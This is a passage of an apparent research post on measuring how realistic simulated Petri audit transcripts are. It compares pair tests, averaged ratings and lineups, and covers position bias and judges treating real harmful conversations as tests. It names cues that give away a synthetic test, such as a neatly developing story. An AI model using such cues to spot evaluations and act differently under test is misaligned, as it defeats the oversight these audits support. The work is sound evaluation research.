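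Win rates can also rank the same two simulations differently depending on what they are compared with. Ahlqvist and colleagues had Opus 4.7 judge two kinds of simulated coding session, one from ordinary Petri and one in which the target ran inside a real coding program. Against real sessions, the ordinary Petri sessions won 15.8% of the time and the second kind won 13.6%. But when the judge compared the two simulations directly, it chose the second kind 59.2% of the time.

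If each kind of session had a single level of realism, a version that beats ordinary Petri 59.2% of the time should win about 22% of its comparisons with real sessions, but it won only 13.6%. Looking at individual tasks, the researchers found 13 contradictions in 250 comparisons. In all 13, swapping the order of the ordinary version and the real session changed the judge's verdict, so inconsistent verdicts may explain those cases. Position is a less likely explanation for the mismatch in the averages, which already balance the two orders. The two simulations may be realistic in different ways, with the judge giving weight to different ones depending on what it is comparing.

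### Do ratings show that win rates are inflated?

Menon also had the judges rate each transcript on its own from 0 to 10, three times, and averaged the ratings. No audit had a higher average than any real transcript, so a judge that always ranked transcripts by these averages would give the audits a win rate of 0%. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the audits won between 28% and 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and between 4.4% and 7% with Opus 4.5. Menon concludes that pair tests often make audits look more realistic than ratings do.

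Part of this gap is statistically expected. Suppose a judge scores an audit higher than a real transcript three times in ten. Comparing single scores gives the audit a 30% win rate for that pair. With averaging of several scores before the comparison, the real transcript nearly always comes out ahead, so the pair adds almost nothing to the audits' overall win rate.

A simple model shows how much of the gap this can explain. Assume that all audits are equally realistic, that all real transcripts are equally realistic, and that each judgment contains a random error of the same size in both designs. Averaging three ratings makes the typical error smaller by a factor of √3. If the audits win a share w of pairs, their expected win rate on averaged ratings is

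Φ(√3 × z(w))

| Win rate in pairs | Expected win rate on averaged ratings | Chance that no audit outscores any real transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.5% | 75% |
| 28% | 16% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 41% | almost none |

The last column is for ten audits and ten real transcripts, as in Menon's experiment. Opus 4.5's win rates were 7% or lower, so 0% on the averages is the most likely outcome even if it judges equally well in both designs. There is no sign that comparing transcripts in pairs inflated the win rates.

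Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, seems to judge worse when it sees two transcripts at once. Even its lower win rate of 28% should have produced some audits that outscored real transcripts, and differences among the transcripts, which surely exist, generally make a clean separation even harder to obtain. Position bias contributes little, since the figures already balance the two orders.

Menon observed that model judges identified audits correctly when they saw them alone but were less certain when they also saw a second transcript. One possible reason is that their reasoning was limited to 2,000 tokens (word fragments), which had to cover both long transcripts in a pair. Human judges faced a similar limit when they had to split five minutes between ELIZA and a person.

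Menon's ratings would allow a fairer test. Each transcript in a pair has three ratings, so single ratings can be compared in nine ways. If the audits win almost none of these comparisons either, counting ties as half a win, then averaging does not explain the result and the judge is better with one transcript at a time.

The perfect separation also depends on which real transcripts Menon used. A language model selected conversations in which a user works through a complex technical problem, and excluded role-play and fiction. Kissane and colleagues used stranger material, and their judge sometimes gave real transcripts very low ratings. Menon's ten ordinary conversations are not enough to show that the ratings are reliable in general.

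### When real transcripts look like tests

Suppose a judge picks an audit transcript about a planned poisoning as the test every time it is paired with a real coding session. The judge may be detecting that the user is artificial, or it may just be picking the more alarming transcript. Kissane and colleagues found evidence of the second by pairing real transcripts with each other.

One control, the pair-test version of a blank trial, used only real transcripts: ten Claude Code sessions, ten WildChat conversations with harmful requests, and ten in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. Sonnet 4.5 mistook the harmful conversations for tests most often and the coding sessions least often. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this pattern. Because every transcript was real, the differences reflect only what each judge treats as suspicious.

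What counts as a good score depends on the kind of transcript. When real transcripts compete with one another, their win rates must average 50%, because every pair has one winner, but the average for a particular kind can be much lower. If real harmful conversations won 25% of their pairs, a harmful audit that won 22% against the same opponents would be almost as convincing as they are. An evaluator who compared that 22% with 50% instead of 25% would try to fix an audit that has little wrong with it.

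*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a companion post from the same research programme, uses the judge's mistakes in a similar way. The researchers gave the auditor a tool that imitates how people write to chatbots. The audits' win rate rose from 23% to 47% when the judge saw only the opening message, but whole transcripts did not become more convincing.

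The judge's explanations suggest why. With the tool, the judge complained of unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21% without it, but it still often objected to harmful content and to stories that developed too neatly. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited harmful content but rarely a neat story. A neat story is therefore a better clue to a synthetic transcript than harmful content, which mostly reflects the judge's assumptions. The auditor could also remove that clue by making the story less neat.

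The number of real transcripts matters as well as their type. In a set of 25, a single real transcript that always looks like a test adds four points to every audit's win rate. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' set of 40, it would add 2.5 points, which is more than the 2% win rate that Opus 4.8 gave ordinary audits. Running more audits doesn't help, because each one is compared with the same odd transcript. The evaluator needs more real transcripts, preferably from many people. The 20 coding sessions in the set of 40 came from a pool that four researchers had donated.

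Another approach is to synthesise less by starting from real conversations. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a new model writes replies within recorded conversations. Models showed awareness of being tested about as often in these simulations as in production. The method works only for situations that have already come up in real use, which excludes many of the disasters testers worry about most.

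### What a lineup would add

Kissane and colleagues tried lineups, which they call "needle-in-a-haystack" tests. They mixed one audit with several real transcripts and asked the judge to find it, but abandoned the method for two reasons. Long coding sessions filled the judge's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, or used up the researchers' quota. The judge also seemed to choose whichever transcript was the odd one out. In one set of tests, it noted that the audit was much longer than the WildChat conversations around it, even though real conversations are often long and tests often short.

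The first objection is serious. Ahlqvist and colleagues excluded real sessions of more than 70,000 tokens so that a pair would fit in the context window when Haiku 4.5 was the judge. Six transcripts of that length would total 420,000 tokens.

A lineup of six has a lower guessing rate than a pair, but on the measure used earlier it gives hardly more information about a subtle fake (0.321 against 0.318) and takes three times the reading. Lineups work better for obvious fakes. Opus 4.8's win rates of 2% and 7% would correspond to missing the audit in about 7% and 22% of lineups of six. By this calculation, 100 lineups would separate the two kinds of audit about as reliably as 320 pairs, but the judge would still read almost as much, 600 transcripts instead of 640.

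Lineups use fewer synthetic items, but this matters less when the judge is a model with no memory of earlier pairs. One audit's win rate against 40 real transcripts already shows where it ranks among them.

A pair includes only one real transcript, so the judge can't see how much real transcripts normally vary. A judge that sees a troubling audit beside one routine coding session has good reason to suspect the audit. If the audit were placed among five real transcripts, two of which also contained troubling requests, the judge would have to look for something else, such as the audit's neat story. This is the diagnostic feature detection proposed for police lineups. It might reduce the suspicion of harmful content that Kissane and colleagues found, but none of the studies here has tested this.

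The risk is that a judge that learns from the fillers what real transcripts look like will also learn whatever those fillers happen to share. If they are all short, it learns that real transcripts are short. The remedy, as in a police lineup where only the suspect has a beard, is better fillers. Here that means real transcripts that vary in length, topic and seriousness as much as real use does.

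One strange real transcript also distorts the results more in a lineup than in pairs. In a set of 25, it appears in 4% of an audit's pairs, but in 20% of its lineups if the evaluator draws five fillers at random for each. With a set of ten, like Menon's, the figures are 10% and 50%. The judge may choose the strange transcript every time it appears, which would make the audit look far more realistic than it is. Lineups made up entirely of real transcripts would expose the problem, since the judge would keep choosing the same one.

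Position is probably harder to control in a lineup than in a pair. The study of summaries cites earlier work in which language models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long text, so a judge might miss an audit in the middle of a lineup. Studies in which models rank lists also suggest that position is harder to control, although they measure quality or relevance instead of realism. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that directly asking for a ranked list produced the most position bias of the list methods it compared.

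In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), moving the best-matching CV up or down a list affected how well a model recommended it, even when the model had more than 100 billion parameters. The study also distinguishes this position bias from a preference for particular ID labels. In a lineup, a judge might favour "transcript 3" wherever it appears, so an evaluator should shuffle the labels separately from the order.

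Repeating the test in different orders would reduce both biases, but the judge would have to read more. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) describes one method for lists of up to 50 items, in which the model picks the best item, the researcher removes it and reshuffles the rest, and the process repeats. A lineup with one audit needs only the first pick, but putting the audit once in each of six places takes six calls with six transcripts each, or 36 transcript readings. With the same number of readings, the judge could compare the audit with each of nine real transcripts in both orders.

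A direct test would give one judge the same audits one at a time, in pairs and in lineups of six, with some lineups containing only real transcripts. If d′ were higher in the lineups for alarming scenarios but not for routine coding, it would suggest that the extra real transcripts had corrected the judge's assumptions about harmful content. If d′ were lower in the lineups for both kinds of audit, it would suggest that Sonnet 4.5's trouble with two transcripts gets worse with six.
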